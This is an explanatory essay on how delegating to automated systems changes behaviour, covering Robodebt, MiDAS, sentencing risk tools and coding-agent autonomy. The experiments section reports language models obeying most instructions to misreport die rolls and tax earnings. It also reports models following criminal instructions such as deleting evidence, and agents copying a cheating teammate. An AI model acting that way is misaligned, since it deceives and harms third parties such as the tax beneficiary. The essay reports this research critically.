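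Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff, who were recommended for diversion, with those just above it, who were otherwise much alike. In the 2019 version of their study, the recommendation made defendants near the cutoff 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and sentences were about 23 per cent shorter for those just below it. Judges did not follow the recommendation automatically, and fewer than half of all the defendants recommended for diversion got it. By comparison, Wisconsin's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with a score like COMPAS's in only about a tenth of cases.

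Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones before and after the tool was introduced. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, because judges became more lenient with low scorers but harsher with high scorers. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason is that judges had aims the tool did not account for. Young people get high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had always followed it. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), concludes that following the tool strictly would have led to less incarceration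 overall but longer sentences for young defendants.

The tool was also not very accurate. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it scored the reoffender higher 58 per cent of the time, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023). A much more complex model with more data reached 59 per cent, so a better formula would have made little difference. Stevenson and Doleac think the task was hard partly because the defendants were so similar, all convicted of low-level nonviolent offences.

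High scores on Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, and low scores did not reduce it. Yet sentences for rape fell overall after the state introduced the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political cover, because a judge who is lenient with someone who then reoffends can expect to be blamed and can cite the low score in defence. If they are right, judges still made the decision but shifted some of the blame to the tool, and a score could be attractive for that reason even to a judge who doubted its accuracy.

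The form of the advice also matters. Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky judges setting bail saw the same risk predictions, but the recommendations attached to them changed, and that change alone affected the judges' decisions. COMPAS gave Wisconsin's judges three bars and no recommended sentence, so its average effect could differ substantially from that of Virginia's tick.

Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, found that judges varied widely in how they used risk assessment and were divided in their attitudes to it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial release decisions, suggests one reason for reluctance: a score that misrepresents someone's risk can damage the judge's legitimacy.

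Stevenson and Doleac's appendix lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. These counts measure how widely the scores have spread, but are a poor guide to how much judges have delegated. Even clear effects on judges can fade quickly. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compared cases before and after a large Texas county introduced risk assessment for bail from one day to the next. Detention before trial fell by 8.5 per cent and the use of bonds that required no money rose by 6.5 per cent, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

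## Robodebt: from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week

Unlike Wisconsin's courts, an Australian welfare department took on many times more cases once its officers stopped checking each one.

The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and tried to recover benefits that the government thought it had overpaid. Like MiDAS, a similar system in Michigan, it followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. The lawyer Raymond Sun also notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt was not technically AI. Sums in this section are in Australian dollars.

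### What officers did before 2015

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. For decades, welfare agencies had compared the earnings people declared with the records of other government bodies, such as the tax office. By 2014 the Department of Human Services did this work. A computer found the mismatches and officers investigated them.

Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The figure comes from the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department might claim a debt only after these steps.

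Most mismatches never reached an officer. In November 2014 an official wrote that the department had 260,000 matches for the latest tax year and enough staff for about 30,000 reviews, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people involved in the scheme. The department had not looked at another 866,857 matches from the three previous tax years. At 30,000 reviews a year, clearing that backlog would have taken about 29 years.

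### What changed

The department had previously treated a mismatch with the tax records as a reason to ask questions, but under Robodebt it treated the tax figure as correct unless the person disproved it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* describes this as a shift in the quality of information the department was prepared to base a decision on.

The department wrote to the person, asking them to confirm or correct the figure online. If they agreed with it or did not reply, the software spread the income evenly over the period of work the employer had reported, which was often the whole tax year. It then compared each fortnight's share with what the person had declared at the time. If the averaged income was high enough to reduce that fortnight's benefit, the department claimed the difference as a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty. It could take the money from the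 person's current benefits or tax refund, or send in debt collectors.

The person now had to prove what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many people had moved house since they last claimed. In the 2015 pilots, about 60 per cent of people did not respond.

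Replying could be just as risky. Some people confirmed their annual income because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the department would then average it.

Officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often when the recipient agreed that the result matched their real earnings. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 of the people who had gone through the online system, or 76 per cent, had debts based on averaging.

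### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, truthfully declaring no earnings. Her income from work for the year is $26,000. If her employer reports that she worked the whole tax year, averaging assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, reaching zero at $1,000. The department would conclude that she had been entitled to nothing and owed $6,500, plus a $650 penalty, when in fact she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings in the fortnights when she worked, but this does not help her because she was not claiming benefit then.

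For someone on benefit all year, the errors sometimes cancel out. If a man's earnings alternate between $800 and nothing, the correct reduction is $400 every two fortnights. Averaging treats him as earning $400 in each fortnight and takes off $200 twice, for the same total. But if his earnings alternate between $2,000 and nothing, the correct reduction is only $500, because his benefit can't fall below zero in the fortnight when he works. Averaging would take off $1,000.

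Averaging works well for steady earnings but badly for irregular ones, and people with irregular work are especially likely to need benefits for part of the year. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. In a test on data from 2010–11, averaging produced a debt in 94 per cent of cases.

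The formula was decades old and had apparently caused few complaints. Officers had applied it after a full investigation, so they could see when it did not fit a case. Once the department stopped investigating, it produced large numbers of false debts.

### The officers had also limited the numbers

The officers' work reduced errors but limited how many people the department could pursue. Officials openly wanted to remove this limit. An early draft of the proposal said a digital process would let the department tackle "a pool of residual work which currently exceeds our capacity".

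After the online system opened fully in September 2016, the department sent about 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year. That is a 52-fold increase, but it compares notices with completed reviews and covers only the scheme's busiest period. A Senate committee found that the online system affected at least 200,000 people between November 2016 and March 2017 (Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*), ten times the old yearly total in five months. Over the whole scheme, the department claimed averaged debts from about 433,000 people, or 100,000 a year. That is five times the old number of yearly reviews, and it excludes people who received a notice but no averaged debt.

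The extra cases came mainly from a change in what the department did with discrepancies, not from better detection. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports that in 2017 the acting Ombudsman found the new system did not produce significantly more discrepancies than the manual process had.

Dropping the check led to some expansion even without new software. In July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff began handling cases by hand under the new approach, and the Royal Commission found that even this manual programme dramatically increased the use of averaging. Sending 20,000 notices a week did require the software. But if the department had bought the software and kept the old check, matches would have sat waiting for the same officers to review them, like the unread contracts in the earlier example.

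Recipients now had to do the checking themselves, by finding old payslips or approaching former employers, some of whom had gone out of business. Unlike in the earlier example of the dropped review, the errors mostly hurt other people. But the department also had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries because the online system worked so badly.

The new cases were probably also worth less than the ones officers had already reviewed. Officials expected $1.2 billion from the 866,857 old matches, or about $1,400 each. But officers had picked the riskiest 20,000 files from each year to review, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. It could not establish how many of the later debts were too small to cover the cost of collecting them.

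The Commission concluded that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports. In a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, it also criticised the software's rigidity, noting that the coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them. An officer who noticed that a recipient had worked for only half the year could ask about it, but the software could not.

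### The legal advice of 2014

The law was another obstacle because it required the government to assess income fortnight by fortnight. A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law and policy. On 7 November 2014 one of its policy officials advised that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that the government could not defend the resulting debts in court. On 18 December one of its lawyers wrote, more cautiously, that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

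In February 2015 officials told ministers the scheme would need a change in the law. By March the proposal for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no new law was needed. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. An honest proposal would have had to ask Parliament to change the rules for benefits people had received years earlier.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people, and it did not refer anyone for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

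The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence. It later promised to refund the money it had collected and cancel the remaining debts.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) put the debts that the government had unlawfully claimed at $1.763 billion or more. The government had collected about $751 million from some 381,000 people. A settlement in 2021 added about $112 million in compensation. After the Royal Commission published evidence about what officials had known, the two sides agreed a second settlement in 2025, which the court approved in this judgment in June 2026. It is worth up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to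 them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

About 125,000 people have registered claims, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The law firm running the settlement expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028 (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*).

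The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government had no right to claim. The Royal Commission estimated the net cost before the second settlement at $565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion.

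### Whether the wish for savings came first

Perhaps ministers simply wanted to save money, and automation gave them a way to do it. A good deal of evidence supports this. The government elected in September 2013 had made cutting debt its second priority. By 2014 the department's compliance branch was under growing pressure to do more work, and officials generally saw welfare as a good place to find savings. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister in December 2014, soon described himself as a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

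The pressure for savings therefore predates the scheme, but officials were working on the scheme before Morrison asked for it. Managers in the compliance branch had approved a first paper on the idea by 24 January 2014. In April one of them, Jason Ryman, wrote that he was "all ears" for other data with a "big bang application". Morrison asked for options on 30 December, and by 9 January the proposal was in a draft brief. The officials already had a solution when the minister asked for one, much as the garbage can theory would predict.

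The department also had a problem before it had a solution, unlike in the theory's purest case. In October 2014 an official wrote about "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete". Automated matching had produced a backlog, which became an argument for automating the next step too. To that extent, the department's earlier technology had helped create the demand for Robodebt.

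The wish for savings also does not explain the scheme's size. Its first target of 866,857 people was every unreviewed match from three tax years, not an estimate of how many owed money. To seek savings through the old process, the government would have had to hire many more officers, which would have reduced the savings. Most likely, political pressure made the department want more reviews, and removing the officers let it attempt all of them.

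### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to identify fraud. When a claimant's figures did not match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. It treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. It also spread earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, the same mistake Robodebt made over a longer period.

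Press reports at the time put fraud findings at about five times their usual number. This is a before-and-after comparison, and part of the increase came from searching old claims, as it did in Australia. Michigan also had a financial motive, because the penalty for fraud was four times the amount overpaid.

The agency later reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud findings from the system's first two years. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. The better-known figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of some of these cases. The agency also reversed 44 per cent of the 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that human involvement prevented many errors. The 44 per cent reversal rate also shows how weak a human check can be when staff start from a computer's finding of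 fraud.

Much as in Australia, a mismatch counted as proof unless the person answered, many people did not answer, and accusations rose several-fold once staff no longer had to investigate each one.

### Australian law since Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended considering a body to monitor and audit such systems. None of these measures would rule out automating any kind of decision.

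The government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September it was still consulting. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026) gives agencies guidance on drafting laws that allow automated decisions, including whether people can appeal when an official replaces a computer's decision with a new one.

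At least one proposal would extend automation further than robodebt, which applied a formula to a question that had a correct answer. A bill on the national disability insurance scheme would allow computers to make decisions that involve discretion and judgement, according to a summary of reporting by Barlow in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*.

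On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review (The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*). The government is unlikely to support it because it is preparing its own safeguards (Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*, 2026).

The Royal Commission recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether the law needs to change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented the changes to the budget process. If this rule had existed in 2015, the cabinet committee should have seen the advice from Social Services. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

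Rights of review do little to limit the number of notices sent. People could appeal Robodebt decisions to a tribunal, and in several cases its members ruled that averaging income was not enough to prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income.

Michigan now has a stricter law, which forbids the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must first examine the facts and decide independently. As long as employees have enough time to examine each case, this restores both a limit on how many fraud findings the agency can make and a check on errors.

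## Experiments in which people delegate dishonest tasks to machines

The officials who wanted Robodebt had to explain it to another department, where people objected in writing. Someone who gives a questionable job to a machine may not have to spell out what is wrong with it, and the machine may not object. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested both possibilities with people recruited online in the United States.

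These experiments start from the idea that people find cheating uncomfortable because it makes them look dishonest to themselves or to others. The earlier cost model includes only money and time. If people feel less uncomfortable asking a machine for something dishonest, they may ask more often, even when the machine is no cheaper or faster.

### The die-roll task

In the first experiment, 597 people watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents. A report of ten sixes earned 60 cents, so nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating.

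Köbis and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first group reported the die rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which was not an AI agent. The second group wrote rules for what the program should report for each number from one to six. The third group picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six. The fourth group used a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

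About 95 per cent of the people who reported for themselves were honest about every roll. That share fell to about 75 per cent with the rules, 50 per cent with the example data and 15 per cent with the dial. Because people were assigned to the methods at random, the method must have caused these differences. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were very similar.

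People who set the dial were probably not choosing at random, even though they were honest about as often as random choice would predict (14 per cent, since only one of the seven settings counted as honest). *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same kind of dial with 788 people. Among those who saw the original labels, 31 per cent chose the most profitable setting and only 11 per cent chose the most accurate one.

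The 95 per cent is probably also higher than it would be if people rolled a real die in private, because the researchers here knew every roll, which tends to make people more honest. *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (2021) cites a review of experiments with private rolls in which people took about a quarter of the money they could have gained by lying. The gap between reporting and delegating might therefore be smaller with private rolls.

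Köbis and colleagues had not expected the rules to reduce honesty. A rule that turns a one into a six is plainly a lie, so vagueness can't explain the fall in honesty from 95 to 75 per cent. One possible reason is that people write the rules only once, whereas someone reporting their own rolls has to lie each time, with the true number on the screen.

### Why a vague request is easier to make

Köbis and colleagues think the example data and the dial give people an excuse. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the program work out how to get it, and can claim never to have asked for a lie.

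Suppose a participant would give up 40 cents to avoid writing a dishonest rule, but only 10 cents to avoid turning the dial toward cheating. Since full cheating brings in 25 cents, this person cheats with the dial but writes honest rules. The program is free in both cases, so it is the greater discomfort of writing a dishonest rule that prevents the cheating.

Companies give machines vague goals too. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing software that was set to maximise profit and urged drivers to move to create a shortage and raise fares. A manager could set that goal without having to tell any driver to help create a shortage.

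The experiments measured people's requests, though, and the discomfort is inferred from them. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern in the answers.

Engelmann and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, tested more directly whether people cheat because they can claim not to know what the machine will do. They showed half of their participants a table of what the program would report at each setting, which should have made those participants more honest if the explanation were right. The table made no detectable difference, even though people who had it tried more than seven settings on average before choosing. The average setting was 4.28 out of 7 with the table and 4.09 without it.

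Changing the labels at the ends of the dial to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" lowered the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56, and the most common choice switched from the most dishonest setting to the honest one. A fifth of the participants still chose to cheat as much as possible.

People therefore seem to be bothered more by having to call the act cheating than by knowing what the machine will do. But some people who chose "maximize profit" may not have seen it as cheating, because the label was neutral and earning money is a normal reason to take part in a paid experiment.

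### Worse requests without more delegation

When participants in the second experiment could choose whether to delegate, about half did so, whichever method they had. Köbis and colleagues had expected more of them to delegate with the example data and the dial. These vaguer methods did change what people asked for.

The offer to delegate itself led to more dishonesty. It was made at random, so the whole group that received it can be compared with the people who had no program, even though those who chose to delegate may have been less honest to begin with. Of the 200 people offered the dial, 99 used it, and about 15 of those were honest. Even if the other 101 all reported honestly, only 58 per cent of the group would have been honest, against about 95 per cent of those without a program.

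The experiments show less about new work, because everyone had ten rolls to report and nobody could use the program to take on more. In later experiments, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. This is some evidence that people don't hand over everything they can, but it is limited because delegating a die-roll report saves almost no effort.

The setting also differed from a workplace because the researchers supplied the machine and participants had no boss or auditor. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which could discourage people whose employer keeps the logs.

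### Whether people and machines obey

In another set of experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English, one for a human agent and one for a language model. Scientific American quotes one participant who hinted, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". By the participants' own account, about 25 per cent of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same as with the rules. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to.

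A version about tax, with 695 people, did find a small difference. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their earnings for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and humans to declare 85.0 per cent. Most participants said they supported the Red Cross, which partly addresses the objection that cheating at dice hurts nobody.

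So people will ask a machine to do things they would not do themselves, but it is doubtful that they ask it for much more than they would ask another person. In the experiments, though, the other person was an anonymous stranger. Asking a colleague to falsify a tax return would probably be far more embarrassing, and the colleague might report it.

Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they complied. Across the two tasks, the human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though Köbis and colleagues offered them a bonus for reporting what the instructions' writer wanted. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 also obeyed dishonest instructions meant for humans, and many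 humans refused those meant for machines, so the wording of the instructions can't explain the gap.

Switching from human to machine agents can increase cheating even if nobody asks for more of it. The human agents in these experiments limited cheating by refusing some dishonest requests, without being told to. They had little to lose by refusing, however, and an employee who could be fired might refuse less often.

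Köbis and colleagues then tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, a reminder that misreporting this particular result is dishonest, or a ban on misreporting it. They put the message either in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions from whoever runs the model, or at the end of the user's request.

In the die-roll task, GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received. The other three mostly kept cheating unless the message was a flat ban placed at the end of the user's request. In the tax task, milder messages placed there usually stopped the cheating, except with Llama.

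A user who wants to cheat will not add a ban on cheating. The company running the model would have to add it automatically, and would need to know in advance which kinds of cheating to forbid. Its customers might not want the ban either. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent based on its past reports, participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

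### Delegating a moral decision

People can be willing to delegate a moral decision without behaving any worse. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) studied that willingness in two experiments with 5,639 people. Participants chose between real donations of $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could also delegate the decision to an AI or to another participant, and chance determined which of the two was available.

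In the first experiment, which mostly involved students, 17 per cent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75 per cent when it was a person. In larger German and American samples, the figures were 27.8 per cent for an AI and 18.3 per cent for a person. Unlike in the die-roll task, the kind of delegate available changed how many people delegated.

When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, people in the larger samples delegated slightly more often to the AI and less often to a person. They also rated AI's moral abilities higher when they faced a real decision and could delegate it to an AI. Hüholt and Szech think people convince themselves to trust the AI because they want to avoid responsibility for the decision.

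Participants had no money of their own at stake, and the AI had learned from the choices of people who decided for themselves. There is no reason to think the children ended up worse off.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could involve ChatGPT if they accepted a much longer experiment. About 35 per cent did, and they gave away significantly less than the others. Generous people were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which makes it less convincing that those who did so gave less simply because they were more selfish to begin with. Some of them seem to have accepted the longer experiment to reduce their moral discomfort.

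Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports an experiment in which groups faced a shared loss that they could avoid only if enough members gave up money. The groups cooperated more when they acted through artificial agents. The paper also cites earlier work with the opposite tendency, in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people who could secretly delegate to a language model did so about 41 per cent of the time, with no measurable effect on payoffs.

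Even a helpful machine might have worse effects in the long run. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI at first increases cooperation, but cooperative people then become rarer and demand for such AI falls as a result.

### Newer models and the missing price experiment

No independent attempt to replicate the Köbis experiments has come to light. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025) checked a related study, in which AI-written advice encouraging dishonesty increased it by about 15 per cent. *Replication Report* re-ran the analysis on the original data and confirmed the direction and size of the effect. Such a check can catch calculation errors, but it can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

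The results on obedience are also becoming out of date, because companies have released many newer models. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models in a simulated company, and 12 of them followed criminal instructions at least half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the four that resisted, had obeyed 98 per cent of the requests to cheat fully at dice, so a model that refuses to help cover up a violent crime may still misreport a number.

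*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested whether agents copy a cheating teammate and found even wider differences between models. When the teammate stayed silent, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did. Copying a teammate is different from obeying a dishonest user, but these results suggest that a figure such as 95 per cent applies to particular models rather than to machines in general.

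None of these experiments shows what happens when delegating takes more or less money, time or effort. The dial required one setting and the rules required six, so the two methods differed in effort as well as discomfort, and the results can't separate the two effects. Delegating required Tontrup and Sprigman's participants to wait, but the reported comparison is between ChatGPT and an ordinary program, not between a long wait and a short one.

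*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people on what they would pay for AI agents. The median answers ranged from $8.99 a month for help at work to $2 for mental health and emotional support. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but did not offer significantly larger amounts. Respondents may act differently when they have to pay.

No known experiment randomly varies the price people pay to delegate and records what they hand over. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could offer the same program free, for five cents or for twenty, with either set of labels on the dial, and give participants more tasks than they had time to do themselves. They could then measure how much price affects the number of tasks people delegate, and compare the two sets of labels to see whether moral discomfort affects that number as well as the honesty of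 the requests.

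## Coding agents and work that would not have been done

Programmers can use AI agents to take on more work, unlike the participants in the dice experiments, who had no such option with their machines. Software teams usually have a long list of minor bugs and features they would like to add but have no time for, and since early 2025 they have had agents that can work through it.

A coding agent is a language model with access to a programmer's files. The programmer describes a job, such as finding out why a page loads slowly. The agent reads the relevant code, changes it, runs the program's tests and uses any errors to correct the change. It stops when it finishes or needs an answer, or when the programmer interrupts it. Anthropic uses the word "turn" for the work between a request and the next stop.

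Claude Code normally shows the programmer each action it proposes, such as editing a file or running a command, and asks permission before taking it. Programmers can also switch on automatic approval, which lets the agent carry out every step without asking.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users rely more on automatic approval, which removes a human step. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had reached 750 sessions.

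Some of this difference may come from which users reach 750 sessions. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Others may have wanted automatic approval all along but taken a while to change the default setting.

In the earlier example, reviewing each step at 50 cents raised the cost of a 100-step task from $24 to $74. Automatic approval removes most of this kind of review cost. It also frees the programmer to start a second agent on something else, so it can increase the number of tasks handed to agents as well as how independently they do each one.

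Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but only about a third of interruptions supplied a correction or missing technical context. In 17 per cent of them, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already got enough help. The interruption rate also can't show whether anyone looked at the other 91 per cent of turns, because a person who has stopped watching doesn't interrupt.

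People are also less involved when the work is harder. Other companies build agents on Claude through Anthropic's public API, which lets their software call the model. A person had some part in 87 per cent of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

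An unchecked error in coding usually does less harm than one did under Robodebt, because programmers can undo most changes to code. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions on its API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude produced this estimate by judging each action separately, and it could not see what customers' systems did with the results.

### Trust or better models

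The median turn lasted around 45 seconds throughout the study, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. The growth described earlier, from under 25 minutes to over 45, was at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. So the most ambitious uses grew while typical use hardly changed, although new, cautious users could have hidden longer turns among established users.

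This growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust matters as well as capability. Its own staff had some reason to trust Claude Code more, because between August and December 2025 its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

But better models may also take time to change what people do. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a study of developers at 500 companies that use Cursor, another coding tool. Cursor ran the study with Suproteem Sarkar, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school. After two much stronger models came out in late 2025, developers first did more work of the same difficulty, and began handing over harder tasks only four to six weeks later. If people take different lengths of time to discover what a new model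 can do, a sudden jump in capability will produce a gradual rise in use.

There is also direct evidence that more capable models raise developers' output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed developers who started using Claude Code in its first three weeks. The tool's effect on their output stabilized while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 replaced them. Users of an older tool, whose model did not change during the period, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models mattered more than practice.

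Those measurements covered how much code people produced, not how long the agent ran, so trust could still explain part of the growth in turn length. Anthropic notes that faster models and parallel agents shorten turns, while harder jobs lengthen them. The longest turns became shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and people back from their holidays may have swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work. Turn length is therefore a weak measure of trust, though the rise in automatic approval also suggests that trust grew.

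People can also let an agent work for longer without letting it choose the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. When Claude made most of the planning decisions too, it took about 16 actions per request, compared with about eight when the person kept control of execution. The percentages are rough because an AI model classified the decisions, but they suggest that most new tasks still start with something a person wants done.

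### What Anthropic's engineers reported

None of these figures shows whether the work would have happened anyway. The most direct evidence on that comes from Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, which gives a rough figure for the new-task margin.

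Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* specified in its question that "no one would have done it" without Claude. This wording excludes tasks that would otherwise have gone to a colleague, and so addresses one of the main rival explanations for growth. It doesn't clearly exclude tasks that somebody would have done a year later.

Engineers' examples included interactive data dashboards, documentation, extra testing, and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. They also fixed more "papercuts", small problems such as badly structured code that slow everybody down a little. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. In the company's Claude Code records, 8.6 per cent of tasks were papercut fixes, which staff said they would usually have put off. This supports the general claim, but not the specific figure of 27 per cent.

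Anthropic's staff also delegated more than papercuts. Between February and August 2025, the share of their Claude Code sessions that involved building new features rose from 14 to 37 per cent, and the share that involved design or planning rose from 1 to 10 per cent. These increases don't show that staff did more of this work in total, because Anthropic compared samples of sessions and did not measure the overall volume.

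The interviews fit the cost model well. One engineer would probably not use Claude for a task that takes less than ten minutes, as one would expect if explaining a task takes some effort however short the task is. Another found Claude most useful where checking the work is easy compared with creating it. More than half of the staff said they could fully delegate no more than 20 per cent of their work. Staff also said that 44 per cent of what they did with Claude was work they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. The model leaves out boredom, and an agent that takes over boring work could lead people to delegate new tasks even if its price stayed the same.

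The 27 per cent figure is imprecise because respondents chose one of five bands, from 0–20 to 80–100 per cent. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the bands, the respondents' true average could be anywhere from 17 to 37 per cent, and an engineer whose real answer was zero was counted as 10 per cent.

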